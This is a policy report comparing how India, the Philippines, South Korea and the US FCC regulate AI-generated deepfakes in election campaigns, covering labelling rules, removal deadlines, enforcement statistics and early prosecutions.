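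Companies whose tools make or spread synthetic material must label it and embed permanent metadata, with a unique identifier that helps trace where it came from. Before a user publishes anything, large social media platforms must also ask whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label it if it is. The Rules require this check because some users may lie, whereas the Commission relies on parties to be honest about their own material. Platforms must also remind users at least once every three months of the platform's rules and the consequences of breaking them (SCC Online, 2026). According to the law firm Sagus Legal, these reminders must cover penalties under the Information Technology Act and the new criminal code.

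The amendment cut the time a platform has to remove unlawful material from 36 hours to three, counted only from a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer. For a complaint about nudity or impersonation, including morphed images, the limit is two hours. Parties also have three hours, but theirs start when they notice the material or anyone reports it.

Two months after the amendment took effect, MeitY proposed a stricter version because it found platforms' compliance with the labelling rule unsatisfactory, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026). The draft would require labels to stay on screen for the whole video, which ThePrint noted would directly affect political advertisers.

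Another proposal would oblige platforms to follow MeitY's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. An official told Hindustan Times in August that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of its package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). The change would give MeitY's soft law nearly the force of a delegated rule, but it would not do the same for the Election Commission's letters to parties.

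### One cloned voice, step by step

Suppose that, a week before a state election, a party's official account posts a recording in which a rival candidate seems to admit taking bribes. The party cloned his voice to make the recording and did not label it as AI-generated.

The recording breaks the October 2025 advisory in at least three ways. It has no opening label, it doesn't name its maker, and it misrepresents a person's voice without consent. The Commission can tell the party to remove it within three hours and can send a notice under the Model Code asking for an explanation, but the missing label carries no fine. If the party complies, the matter may well end there, with a warning to whoever posted the clip.

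If the party refuses, the Commission has to rely on the Information Technology Rules. Each state has nodal officers, whom the government has designated to send removal notices to platforms. Once an officer sends a notice under section 79(3)(b) and rule 3(1)(d), the platform has three hours to remove the recording. The officer has to say which law the recording breaks. Citing the advisory alone would probably not be enough, but the officer could cite several laws against a false accusation of bribery. A court can also order the removal.

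The rival has a faster option than going to the Commission. He can complain to the platform that someone is impersonating him, and the two-hour limit applies. If the platform rejects his complaint, he can appeal to the Grievance Appellate Committee, though the vote may be over before it decides.

Punishment is slower. The platform can suspend the account and must preserve the evidence, and it may have to disclose the user's identity to the authorities. Police can open a case, but the closest offence, knowingly publishing a false statement about a candidate's character to affect an election, carries only a fine. Cheating by impersonation online carries up to three years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove the cheating, which is much harder than showing that a label was absent. If the party's candidate wins the seat, the rival can ask the High Court to cancel the result for a corrupt practice.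 The rival then has to connect the recording to the winner, which is harder when it came from the party's social media team.

### Enforcement in Bihar and the 2026 state elections

Bihar, which voted in November 2025, was the first test of the October advisory. LatestLY reported that the Commission's observers were closely monitoring the campaign, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of the unlabelled clips they found, the notices the Commission sent to parties or the posts that parties removed. It is also unclear whether the Commission ever asked to see the records that parties were supposed to keep. There is too little public evidence to tell whether parties mostly obeyed the advisory.

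In the spring of 2026, Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry elected their legislatures. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) says that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 social media posts and links between 15 March and 19 April. This total does not show how much AI content was removed. It includes police cases, clarifications and rebuttals as well as removals, so some of the posts may have stayed online alongside an official denial. It also covers every kind of violation, including false stories about voting machines and posts that might cause disorder, and the Commission gave no separate figure for AI.

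The same press note reports 323,099 complaints through C-Vigil, an app citizens can use to report breaches of the Model Code. Officials resolved about 96% of them within 100 minutes. The app takes complaints about any breach of the Code, not only those involving AI, and "resolved" could also mean that an official looked into a complaint and found nothing wrong. Neither figure measures the share of AI complaints that ended in a penalty or a compulsory removal.

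IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) describes three tools the government has been building: SAHYOG, a central portal for sending removal notices to platforms, and two detection programs, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. These should help officials get clips removed. They do less to enforce the labelling duty, because officers have little reason to send a notice about a harmless clip that lacks a label.

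In March 2026, the Kerala police opened a case over an AI-generated video on X that allegedly showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the Election Commission in a misleading and defamatory way. The police acted on information that came partly from the Commission, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI* (2026). They brought the case against both X and the account that posted the video (ETV Bharat, 2026), which puts more pressure on a platform than a removal notice does. Opening a case only starts an investigation, and many cases never reach trial.

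That same week the Kerala police also demanded the removal of posts about a Commission document that bore a BJP seal. Their notice, dated 24 March, relied on section 79(3)(b) and rule 3(1)(d), the same provisions that an officer would use against a cloned voice. According to The South First, it called a post "a direct affront to a respected national institution". The Kerala police were under the Commission's control at the time because the Model Code was in force. The Commission can evidently have embarrassing posts about itself taken down, as well as having deepfakes removed within three hours, and the police justified both as protecting the election.

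### Complaints of uneven treatment

Opposition parties and some commentators argue that officials respond faster when a synthetic video targets the government. Joy's *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* reports that the January 2025 advisory came days after Delhi police had opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi, over AI videos of Modi and Shah. The BJP had filed several police complaints. AAP replied that the accusations were politically driven, according to BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content*.

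Partisan policing occurs under both ruling-party and opposition governments. During the 2024 campaign, police in Kolkata, in the then opposition-governed state of West Bengal, threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister. Modi publicly enjoyed a similar video of himself. Tech Policy Press treats this as political one-upmanship and faults the Commission, MeitY and parties across the spectrum for their responses to synthetic media. The two videos had much the same legal position, and what happened to the people who shared them depended largely on how the politician and the local police felt about the video.

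The Commission has responded in general terms. In July 2026 the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, told media officers that the Constitution, electoral laws and written instructions guide every action the Commission takes, according to IANS's *ECI Actions Based on Constitution and Electoral Laws* (2026). He was not replying to a particular complaint about AI. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because lawful enforcement can still affect one party more than another. A breakdown of the 11,000 posts by party would be a better answer, but the Commission's press note doesn't include one.

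## How did the Philippine election commission regulate AI in campaigns?

Like Brazil's electoral court, the Philippine Commission on Elections (COMELEC) writes binding campaign rules, but it investigates election offences and prosecutes them in the ordinary courts instead of trying them itself. It wrote its AI rule, Resolution 11064, for the midterm elections of 12 May 2025, when Filipinos chose half of the Senate, the whole House of Representatives and thousands of local officials.

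### From a proposed ban to a disclosure rule

COMELEC's chairman, George Garcia, started with a much harsher proposal. After sending a 28 May 2024 memorandum about the threat of deepfakes, he said he would try to persuade the other commissioners to ban both deepfakes and AI from campaigns, according to Daily Tribune's *Comelec raises alarm of AI deepfake use during 2025 polls* (2024). He also wanted candidates who used them to face charges and disqualification, according to PTV News' *Comelec wants raps, DQ vs. poll bets who use AI, deepfake*.

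On 18 July COMELEC held a forum at the University of the Philippines College of Law for academics, lawyers, political parties, technology specialists and election watchdogs. Garcia asked them to help write guidelines because no Philippine law defined AI or deepfakes, or punished their misuse. Manila Bulletin's *Comelec launches task force to fight 2025 poll disinformation* reports that the commission acknowledged the limits of existing election law but said it would still use its "broad and plenary rule-making powers".

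The commissioners adopted the resolution on 17 September, and it took effect nine days later. They had dropped a proposed total ban on AI and instead let candidates use it if they disclosed it. This was probably wise, since a total ban would have covered a candidate who used AI to remove background noise from a speech.

### What Resolution 11064 requires

The disclosure duty covers online campaign material from candidates and parties. A notice must state that AI has manipulated the content, describe the manipulation in detail, and confirm that everyone shown gave prior consent. Videos must carry a written and spoken notice at the beginning and end. Audio clips need a spoken notice at both ends, which makes it harder to remove than the Indian label, which comes only at the start. Campaigns must also use watermarks, metadata or similar technology to show when they made the material and how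 they edited it.

For images, the text of the notice must be at least as large as the largest text in the material. If a candidate's Facebook graphic has "SANTOS FOR MAYOR" across the whole picture, the explanation and the consent statement must be in letters at least as large. To comply, a designer would probably have to drop either the slogan or the AI-generated content.

The consent statement has an even stronger effect, because a candidate who makes a synthetic video of a rival will almost never have the rival's permission and so can't truthfully include the statement. The rule comes close to banning AI attack videos, including obvious jokes, but still lets candidates clone their own voices.

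COMELEC's definition of deepfakes includes still images as well as video and audio. Its rules also cover cheapfakes and softfakes. Cheapfakes are authentic pictures or videos placed in a new context to change their meaning, which requires no AI. Softfakes are media with subtle edits that viewers often can't notice.

Making and spreading any of these can be an election offence, for private citizens as well as candidates, if the purpose is to spread disinformation or misinformation for or against a candidate, or about COMELEC and the election system. The same article covers bots, fake accounts, fake news and AI content without the required notice. An unlabelled AI picture of a sunset is not an offence without that purpose, but the task force that enforces the resolution can still tell the candidate to explain it and ask the platform to remove it.

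The resolution takes its offence from section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, which bans false and alarming reports. A conviction can bring one to six years in prison without probation, a lifetime ban from public office and the loss of the right to vote. The code's ban covers only reports meant to disrupt the election or confuse voters, but the resolution's "misinformation" includes false statements by people who believe them. Lokin (2025) argues in the Philippine Law Journal that punishing such statements may be unconstitutional.

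Platforms have one AI duty of their own. Once the task force tells a platform that content it hosts was manipulated with AI, the platform must take "reasonable" steps to show this to viewers.

### The dispute over private accounts

The registration of campaign accounts caused more trouble than the AI notices. Under COMELEC's rule for the 2022 elections, as Lokin describes it, candidates had to register their official accounts, and the commission treated any other page that existed mainly to endorse a candidate as one of that candidate's own. Resolution 11064 instead required whoever ran such a page to register it. For example, a student with a fan page for a senator would have had to register it and submit a copy of an identity document and a notarised promise not to spread disinformation. If she didn't, COMELEC could ask the platform to take the page down.

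On 30 October 2024 Makabayan, a left-wing bloc of current and former members of Congress, wrote to COMELEC that the rule was "overbroad" and raised concerns about free speech and privacy (Chi, 2024, *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*). On 3 November Garcia said the rule would not infringe on candidates' freedom of expression, and COMELEC's position was that the rules did not police campaign content (ABS-CBN, 2024, *Comelec*). Two days later Garcia met Antonio Tinio, president of the Alliance of Concerned Teachers, who told the Inquirer afterwards that Garcia "conceded that it is an overreach" (*Comelec may repeal rule on socmed accounts registration*, 2024).

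COMELEC amended the rule on 13 November through Resolution 11064-A. The amendment required only candidates and parties to register, and dropped the affidavits and sanctions for private individuals. Its stated reason, quoted in PTV News' *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*, was that freedom of expression is a "cornerstone of a democratic society".

Chi reports that the commission also lost the power to request the removal of private individuals' campaign posts, but this seems true only of posts by people who had failed to register. NDV Law's guide to the amended text, *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, lists the prohibited acts as unchanged, and the prohibitions apply to "any individual". Someone with no link to a campaign who posts a deepfake of a senator can therefore still face a complaint and a removal request.

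Garcia's claim that the rules don't police content is accurate for registration and labelling, which deal with who is campaigning and how they present their material. Enforcing the prohibited acts does involve policing content, because the task force has to decide whether a post is false before it can act. Some of those posts are about COMELEC itself, so the commission also judges whether its critics' claims are true.

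### What the task force did in the midterms

The Task Force KKK sa Halalan, whose initials stand for the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice, enforces the rules. COMELEC created it in 2023 as Task Force Kontra Fake News. When the task force receives a report, it preserves the evidence before ordering the person reported to explain. It files any complaint with COMELEC's own law department.

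Many candidates missed the registration deadline of 13 December 2024. By February 2025 only 29 of the 66 Senate candidates had complied, as had 85 of the 155 party-list groups, which compete for a reserved share of seats in the House. Aning (2025) reports these figures in *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners*, along with COMELEC's threat to have the other candidates' accounts taken down. At least three Senate candidates said they had not been officially told of this. Ten of the 29 who complied belonged to Makabayan, the bloc that had complained about the rule. It isn't clear whether the task force carried out the threat.

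The task force brought its first case in February against Jeryll Respicio, a candidate for vice mayor in Isabela province, over Facebook videos claiming to show how someone could hack the counting machines. The complaint concerned his claims about the election, not synthetic content, and relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act, a law Congress had passed, according to the Inquirer's *'Misinformation, disinformation can make or break 2025 polls'*. Garcia denied that the commission was being thin-skinned and said it had a duty to protect the election.

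In April the task force used Resolution 11064 against four candidates in Masbate province. An emergency alert headed "Emergency Alert: Extreme" had listed their names and the offices they were seeking. No AI was involved. COMELEC treated the alert as possible fake news and gave the candidates five days to explain (Argosino, 2025, *Masbate bets issued show cause orders over alert system use*). The commission also threatened to request the content's removal, although people had already received the alert.

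The fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph examined 35 altered claims between 11 February and 10 May. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, found that 11 of them probably used deepfake technology. One video made the president's wife appear to dance in support of a rival slate of Senate candidates, and another showed a Makabayan member of Congress among armed insurgents. The other 24 claims used simpler methods, such as doctored images and selective cutting, which supports COMELEC's decision to cover cheapfakes as well.

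The government's count is much larger than the fact-checkers'. In March its cybercrime centre said it was detecting 200 to 300 deepfakes a day, according to the Inquirer's *Deepfakes, cyber attacks seen to rise as 2025 elections approaches*. That figure probably includes a lot of material unrelated to the election, such as investment scams using celebrities' faces. The fact-checkers' count is too low because it includes only the claims they chose to check.

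The task force formally opened its monitoring centre on 9 May, three months into the Senate campaign and one day before campaigning ended. According to PTV News' *24/7 threat monitoring center launched vs. online disinformation*, analysts there could use software to detect AI-generated content "within minutes" and then ask the platform to take it down.

TikTok shut down three covert influence networks and deleted more than a million fake or spam accounts aimed at Filipino users, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. The information technology department said that Meta had removed some election disinformation within an hour, but Newsbytes.PH notes that the department did not identify any of it. Neither claim shows how many removals COMELEC had requested, and a platform that agrees to a request is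 still acting voluntarily.

COMELEC doesn't seem to have published how many AI complaints it received, how many removal requests it sent or how often platforms agreed, so the share of complaints that ended in a penalty or a compulsory removal can't be calculated. There is also no public sign of a charge over a deepfake or of any conviction under the resolution.

In *Meta Oversight Board Philippine Case on Political Misinformation* (2025), a submission to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, the Philippine election watchdog Legal Network for Truthful Elections argued that the existing legal framework on campaigning limits COMELEC's policies and may not be adequate for modern disinformation. The fake video of the insurgents is an example. COMELEC can use registration to see which accounts belong to a candidate, but registration does little to identify an anonymous account that attacks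 one.

### What happened after May 2025

The resolution was due to expire after the midterms and the parliamentary vote in Bangsamoro, an autonomous Muslim region in the south. COMELEC expected to hold the two votes together, and the resolution gives candidates for the regional parliament the same spring 2025 campaign dates as candidates for the House. But Bangsamoro's vote was postponed until 14 September 2026, so the resolution lasted sixteen months longer there than in the rest of the country, where it ended with the midterms.

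In June 2026, COMELEC ordered Bangsamoro candidates and parties to register their campaign accounts between 22 June and 24 July, citing the 2024 resolution and its constitutional powers (Daily Tribune's *Comelec orders BARMM bets to register official online campaign platforms* (2026)). It had to set new dates because the resolution's original deadline had passed eighteen months earlier. There doesn't seem to be a published count of the accounts registered or of any AI content removed during that campaign.

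The country was also due to elect village and youth councils on 2 November 2026. Resolution 11064 does not mention these elections, and COMELEC doesn't seem to have written separate AI rules for them. It relied on the older offence in the election code. In June, after posts claimed that the village vote had been postponed, it warned that people who spread misleading election information could go to prison, according to Daily Tribune's *Comelec warns vs fake posts claiming barangay polls are postponed* (2026).

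Congress then postponed the vote to 13 November 2028 through Republic Act 12326, according to VERA Files' *NO barangay, SK polls on Dec. 14* (2026). By October COMELEC was correcting the opposite rumour, including a forged announcement with its logo that gave a new date in December. Damicog's *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE* (2026) reports that petitions against the postponement were still before the Supreme Court late that month. A post that COMELEC treated as false in June would have been accurate by October, which is a good reason to be careful about punishing people who spread false information without meaning to mislead.

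The village elections show the drawbacks of tying a rule to particular elections. The statutory offence still applied in 2026, but the duty to label AI content did not, so a village candidate could have published an unlabelled AI video without breaching that duty. Platforms also have little reason to build a labelling system for the Philippines if the duty lasts only a few months. Each new campaign needs another resolution or another set of dates, which candidates have to learn again, and fewer than half of the Senate candidates registered on time in 2025.

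COMELEC corrected its registration rule eight weeks after adopting it, without waiting for it to expire. This weakens the best argument for an expiry date, which is that AI changes quickly and a commission should have to reconsider its rules. Brazil's court similarly amends a standing code, and India's October 2025 advisory applies until further orders.

The 2024 resolution does not cover the May 2028 Philippine presidential election or the rescheduled village vote six months later. COMELEC will probably write a new resolution, as it did for the 2022 and 2025 elections. If it changes only the dates, candidates' AI duties will lapse again after the vote.

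## What did South Korea change by legislating?

South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC), which runs elections and polices campaigns, first dealt with deepfakes without a new law. In January 2022, two months before a presidential election, it issued operating standards for new campaign methods. The legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported that campaigns could use deepfake videos under the standards if they labelled the videos and avoided falsehood and defamation.

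The best-known example was "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", an avatar of the conservative candidate that gave cheeky answers to questions from the public. Yoon won the presidency, and in the local elections that June some candidates from his People Power Party used the avatar to make videos of him appearing to endorse them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the NEC had little authority to act because the election law contained no penalty for such videos. The NEC's standards had the same weakness as the Indian Election Commission's advisories.

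### The ban and the labelling duty

A National Assembly committee took up the problem in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards a rule much like the NEC's, which would allow AI content broadly but require clear labels. They also discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, who later became leader of the People Power Party, turned the discussion towards a ban by arguing that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, although a ban would also need a definition.

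The committee settled on a ban for the 90 days before a vote. It took the 90-day period from an existing rule that bars lawmakers from publishing reports on their own legislative work before a general election.

South Korea added article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. In the 90 days before an election, the article bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-made sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The translation is from *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), a statement by Open Net Korea, a digital rights group that has challenged the article in the Constitutional Court. Violators face prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $35,000), Asia Business Daily reported when the amendment passed.

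South Korea's ban applies whether or not the material is false, harmful or made with consent, and even if it shows no real person. It also covers realistic still images, which Brazil's deepfake ban does not.

Outside the 90 days before an election, campaigns may use realistic AI content if they label it as virtual. Omitting the label can cost up to 10 million won, with heavier penalties for also spreading false information. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban on such content began on 5 March. A candidate could post a labelled recording of her manifesto in her own cloned voice on 4 March, but posting it the next day would have been a crime.

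The Act applies to presidential, parliamentary and local elections (법제처, *공직선거법*, 2024). Unlike the Philippine rules, the ban therefore returns automatically before each of these elections.

### What the law left to the election commission

The NEC still had to decide what "difficult to distinguish from reality" means. In April 2025 it met web portals, online communities and AI chatbot companies to explain its view. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, the NEC's standard is that voters must be able to tell intuitively, with common sense, that the material isn't real. Under that standard, material breaks the law if there is even a slight possibility that someone will take it for real.

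Under the NEC's strict reading, a crude video is allowed only if practically nobody could be fooled by it. In Brazil, by contrast, a defendant can now argue that a video was too crude to pass as a real recording.

Later that month the NEC warned ordinary voters too, while many people were turning their profile pictures into cartoons in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Its examples, reported in 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*, include a voter who makes a deepfake image or cloned voice of a candidate she supports and posts it with an endorsement. A Ghibli-style cartoon would probably be lawful because it is obviously a drawing, but a flattering, realistic picture of the same candidate would not.

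The NEC also publishes a casebook of permitted and forbidden conduct. The March 2026 edition, 중앙선거관리위원회's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), warns that its guidance may change with court rulings or the commission's own interpretations, and that conduct listed as allowed may still be illegal depending on who does it, when and how. The caution is legally sensible, but a volunteer who wants to know whether she can post a video may still have to call the commission's hotline.

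The NEC also has to find the material. It had about 500 people looking for deepfakes before the 2025 presidential election. For the 2026 local elections, it set up a 440-member team on false information and defamation in December 2025 and used Aegis, a detection program developed by the National Forensic Service and an electronics institute. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission increasingly depends on the program and has difficulty identifying content in closed group chats.

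The NEC can't delete illegal posts itself, so it asks platforms to do so. The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* describes the lack of a power to delete or punish immediately as a limitation. Platforms comply with most requests, but slowly. The NEC gave Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party lawmaker, data on 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds from four elections between 2022 and 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that 11,105 of them were still online. Korean platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete a post, and foreign platforms took 13.6.

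About 70% of those posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls, and only 10,898 involved deepfakes. But if foreign platforms handle deepfakes at the same speed, one posted on Instagram two weeks before a vote will often still be there on polling day.

### Enforcement in three elections

The NEC detected 387 deepfake posts between 29 January and 9 April 2024, just before that year's parliamentary election. It apparently reported no one to the police over them, since it described a complaint in May 2025 as its first.

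For the presidential election of 3 June 2025, the NEC asked platforms to delete 10,510 posts, about 27 times the earlier number. AI tools had improved a great deal in between, but part of the increase may come from closer monitoring, because the NEC counts only the posts it finds.

The May 2025 complaint, filed five days before the vote, concerned three people who ran YouTube channels. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the allegations included 35 posts with images of candidates in prison uniforms and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The material targeted both main candidates, Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo.

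Deletion requests for the 2026 local elections had reached 8,832 by 20 May. By then the NEC had also filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one formal step for every 250 deletion requests. A week later the count was 10,319, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. This seems to be the last figure the authorities published before the vote. Requests were rising by about 200 a day, so the final total was probably between 11,000 and 12,000.

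In May, during that campaign, an AI-generated photo showed a man from behind, in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, carrying shopping through a market. He looked like Cho Kuk, the party's leader, who was running in a parliamentary by-election. The photo had attracted thousands of views by the time his campaign denied making it. It attacked nobody, but it probably broke the ban if a supporter posted it to help him. NEC officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often complain that the commission interferes with posts made "out of fan support".

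In the other, more serious case, police investigated allegations that a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam province had made and spread deepfake videos to defame an opponent. Investigators suspected public officials of involvement, according to *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor.

The police totals are larger but don't show how many cases involved AI. *경찰, '6·3 지선' 선거사범 4191명 검거...가짜뉴스 유포 32.5%* (박, 2026) reports that police caught 4,191 suspected election offenders between 3 February and 3 June. They had sent 265 of them to prosecutors and detained eight. About 1,360 of the suspects (32.5%) were accused of spreading fake news, a category that includes falsehoods written without AI.

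The time limit for prosecuting offences in this election ran out on 3 December 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026). Any further convictions will therefore come mostly from cases already in court.

### Which case was the first?

News reports describe several events as the first case under the deepfake rules. The YouTubers' case in May 2025 was the first criminal complaint under the 90-day ban. The first penalties came in December 2025, when a local NEC branch in North Gyeongsang province fined two people 5 million won each for leaving out the required label. Only the labelling duty applied because the vote was more than five months away. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) calls the December case the first enforcement, which is right if enforcement means a penalty.

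In February 2026 the NEC reported a would-be candidate for district mayor in Ulsan to the police. He had posted a fake news report, with an AI-generated newsreader, claiming that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. Korea JoongAng Daily and the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* describe this as the first report to the police, but that overlooks the YouTubers.

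*타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* (이, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes the case as the first complaint under a separate provision that increases the penalty for spreading false information with deepfakes. The Ulsan District Court announced on 3 December 2026 that it had convicted the man and fined him 2 million won (about $1,400). The fine is well below the 10 million won minimum for breaking the 90-day ban, but he posted the video before the ban began.

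This appears to be the first conviction under any of the deepfake provisions. The outcome of the YouTubers' case doesn't appear to be public. Including the two people in North Gyeongsang, three people are publicly known to have been penalized, while the NEC flagged more than 21,000 posts over the three elections. The NEC may have imposed other fines that the national press didn't notice. Even so, the criminal penalties in article 82-8 have so far served mainly as a threat, and enforcement has mostly consisted of asking platforms to delete posts.

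### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed a general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Yoo (2026), *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, the country was the second jurisdiction to adopt a comprehensive AI regime, after the European Union.

The Act regulates only three areas, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). It sets rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. It also imposes safety duties on the most powerful models and transparency duties on generative AI.

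Companies must tell users when a service relies on high-impact or generative AI. They must also label what generative AI produces, with a watermark or by other means. They have to assess how high-impact systems affect people's fundamental rights, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, which describes the draft decree that fills in the Act's details.

The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or build it into their services, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. They also reach foreign companies whose systems may affect users in South Korea. A large foreign company without a local address must appoint a representative in the country, who is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the thresholds:

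- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year,
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, or
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company that meets any one of these may need a local representative. A smaller company may also need one if it has paid a fine for ignoring a government order to correct a violation or suspend a service. When the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, presented its plans in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as examples.

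The ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. The law firm Cooley (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $21,000) for companies that fail to tell users about AI, don't appoint a representative, disobey a corrective order or refuse an inspection. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in that much in about 16 minutes, so it probably worries more about a suspension.

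The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will put off fines and investigations except in exceptional cases. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls from some businesses to suspend the duties themselves. Companies are therefore already legally required to label AI output, but they are unlikely to be fined during the grace period if they don't. A critical article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

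After the statute passed, the government still had to write delegated rules. The ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but released it on 8 September. The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December, ending a month before the Act began to apply. Much of the practical detail is in ministry guidelines, which another IAPP article describes as interpretive and not legally binding. A company that wants to know whether its label is good enough is in much the same position as one reading an Indian advisory, except that the Korean guidance explains a binding duty.

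### What the AI Basic Act added in June 2026

The Act had been in force for more than four months when South Koreans voted on 3 June 2026, but it added very little to election enforcement. All the publicly known complaints and fines from that campaign were based on the election act, and there is no sign that the Science Ministry penalised a company over election content. The table shows what each law covers.

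| | Article 82-8 of the election act | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who campaigns, including private individuals | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in their services |
| What it covers | Realistic AI sound, images and video for campaigning | High-impact AI, generative AI and the most powerful models, for any purpose |
| When it applies | Ban in the 90 days before a vote; labelling duty at other times | All the time |
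| Who enforces it | The NEC, police, prosecutors and courts | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Heaviest penalty | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 50 million won | Fine of 30 million won; suspension of the service |
| Position in June 2026 | Fully in force | In force, with fines and most investigations on hold |

Suppose that in April 2026 a volunteer used a commercial video generator to show her candidate helping flood victims, and posted the result. The AI Basic Act required the company behind the generator to mark the video as AI-generated, but placed no duty on the volunteer because she was only a user. The election act forbade her to post the video at all, even with the company's mark. The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) reports that interior minister Yun Ho-jung said that month that campaigning with AI is illegal "regardless of whether" people label it. His statement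 was slightly too broad, since the ban covers only realistic material.

The volunteer in this example faced a heavier penalty than the company would have. The volunteer risked prison or a fine of at least 10 million won. If the company had left out the mark, it would have risked at most 30 million won, and probably nothing during the grace period. This is defensible because the volunteer chose to use the video in a campaign and the company may not have known about it. But the company can mark every video its tool produces, while the NEC has to find the volunteers one at a time.

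The AI Basic Act could become more useful to the NEC later. If most generators marked their output, officials could identify many AI videos without detection software, unless someone had removed the marks. Local representatives would help less with slow deletions, because they answer questions about AI services, and under the election act the platform handles requests to take down an Instagram post. The ministry may have started to impose fines by the next parliamentary election, due in April 2028.

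## What can broadcasting and communications authorities do about generative AI?

A broadcasting authority licenses television stations, so it has more control over them than South Korea's election commission has over platforms. The commission has to ask platforms to delete illegal posts. Many broadcasting authorities, such as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also regulate telephone companies. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, which is the clearest case of an old law being applied to generative AI.

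### The levers and whom they reach

A broadcasting authority's strongest power is over licences. It can set a licence's conditions, refuse to renew it or revoke it, so stations tend to listen even to informal warnings. A government can also misuse this power. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, began an unusually early review of the licences of several ABC-owned stations, and that the company sued, calling the review retaliation for content that President Donald Trump dislikes. If the FCC could punish stations for airing AI fakes, the same officials would decide which fakes to pursue.

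Programme codes set standards for what stations air, such as accuracy in news and fairness to the people shown. They rarely cover how a programme is made, so a fabricated interview breaks the code whether an actor or an AI system supplied the voice. Advertising rules can require a station to ask who paid for an advertisement, name the payer on air and keep a record. Telephone law covers whether the person called consented and whether the caller gave a true number.

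Suppose a news channel airs a synthetic video of a finance minister resigning, and the same video spreads on a social network. The authority knows who runs the channel, can demand a recording and an explanation, and can fine the company, because the channel chose to air the video. The social network didn't choose the post and in most countries needs no broadcasting licence, so the authority would need a separate law on platforms to act against it. The company whose software made the video is even harder to reach, since it neither aired nor hosted the video.

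### The law and the fake Biden calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts robocalls. A caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent to use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" on a call to a mobile phone. Congress didn't define "artificial" or "prerecorded". In November 2023 the FCC opened an inquiry into how the Act applied to AI, and said that the law appeared to cover voice cloning.

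Two months later, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged a fake recording of President Joe Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. He wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and had an acquaintance, a street magician, turn it into audio for $150 with ElevenLabs software. The message told voters to "save" their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

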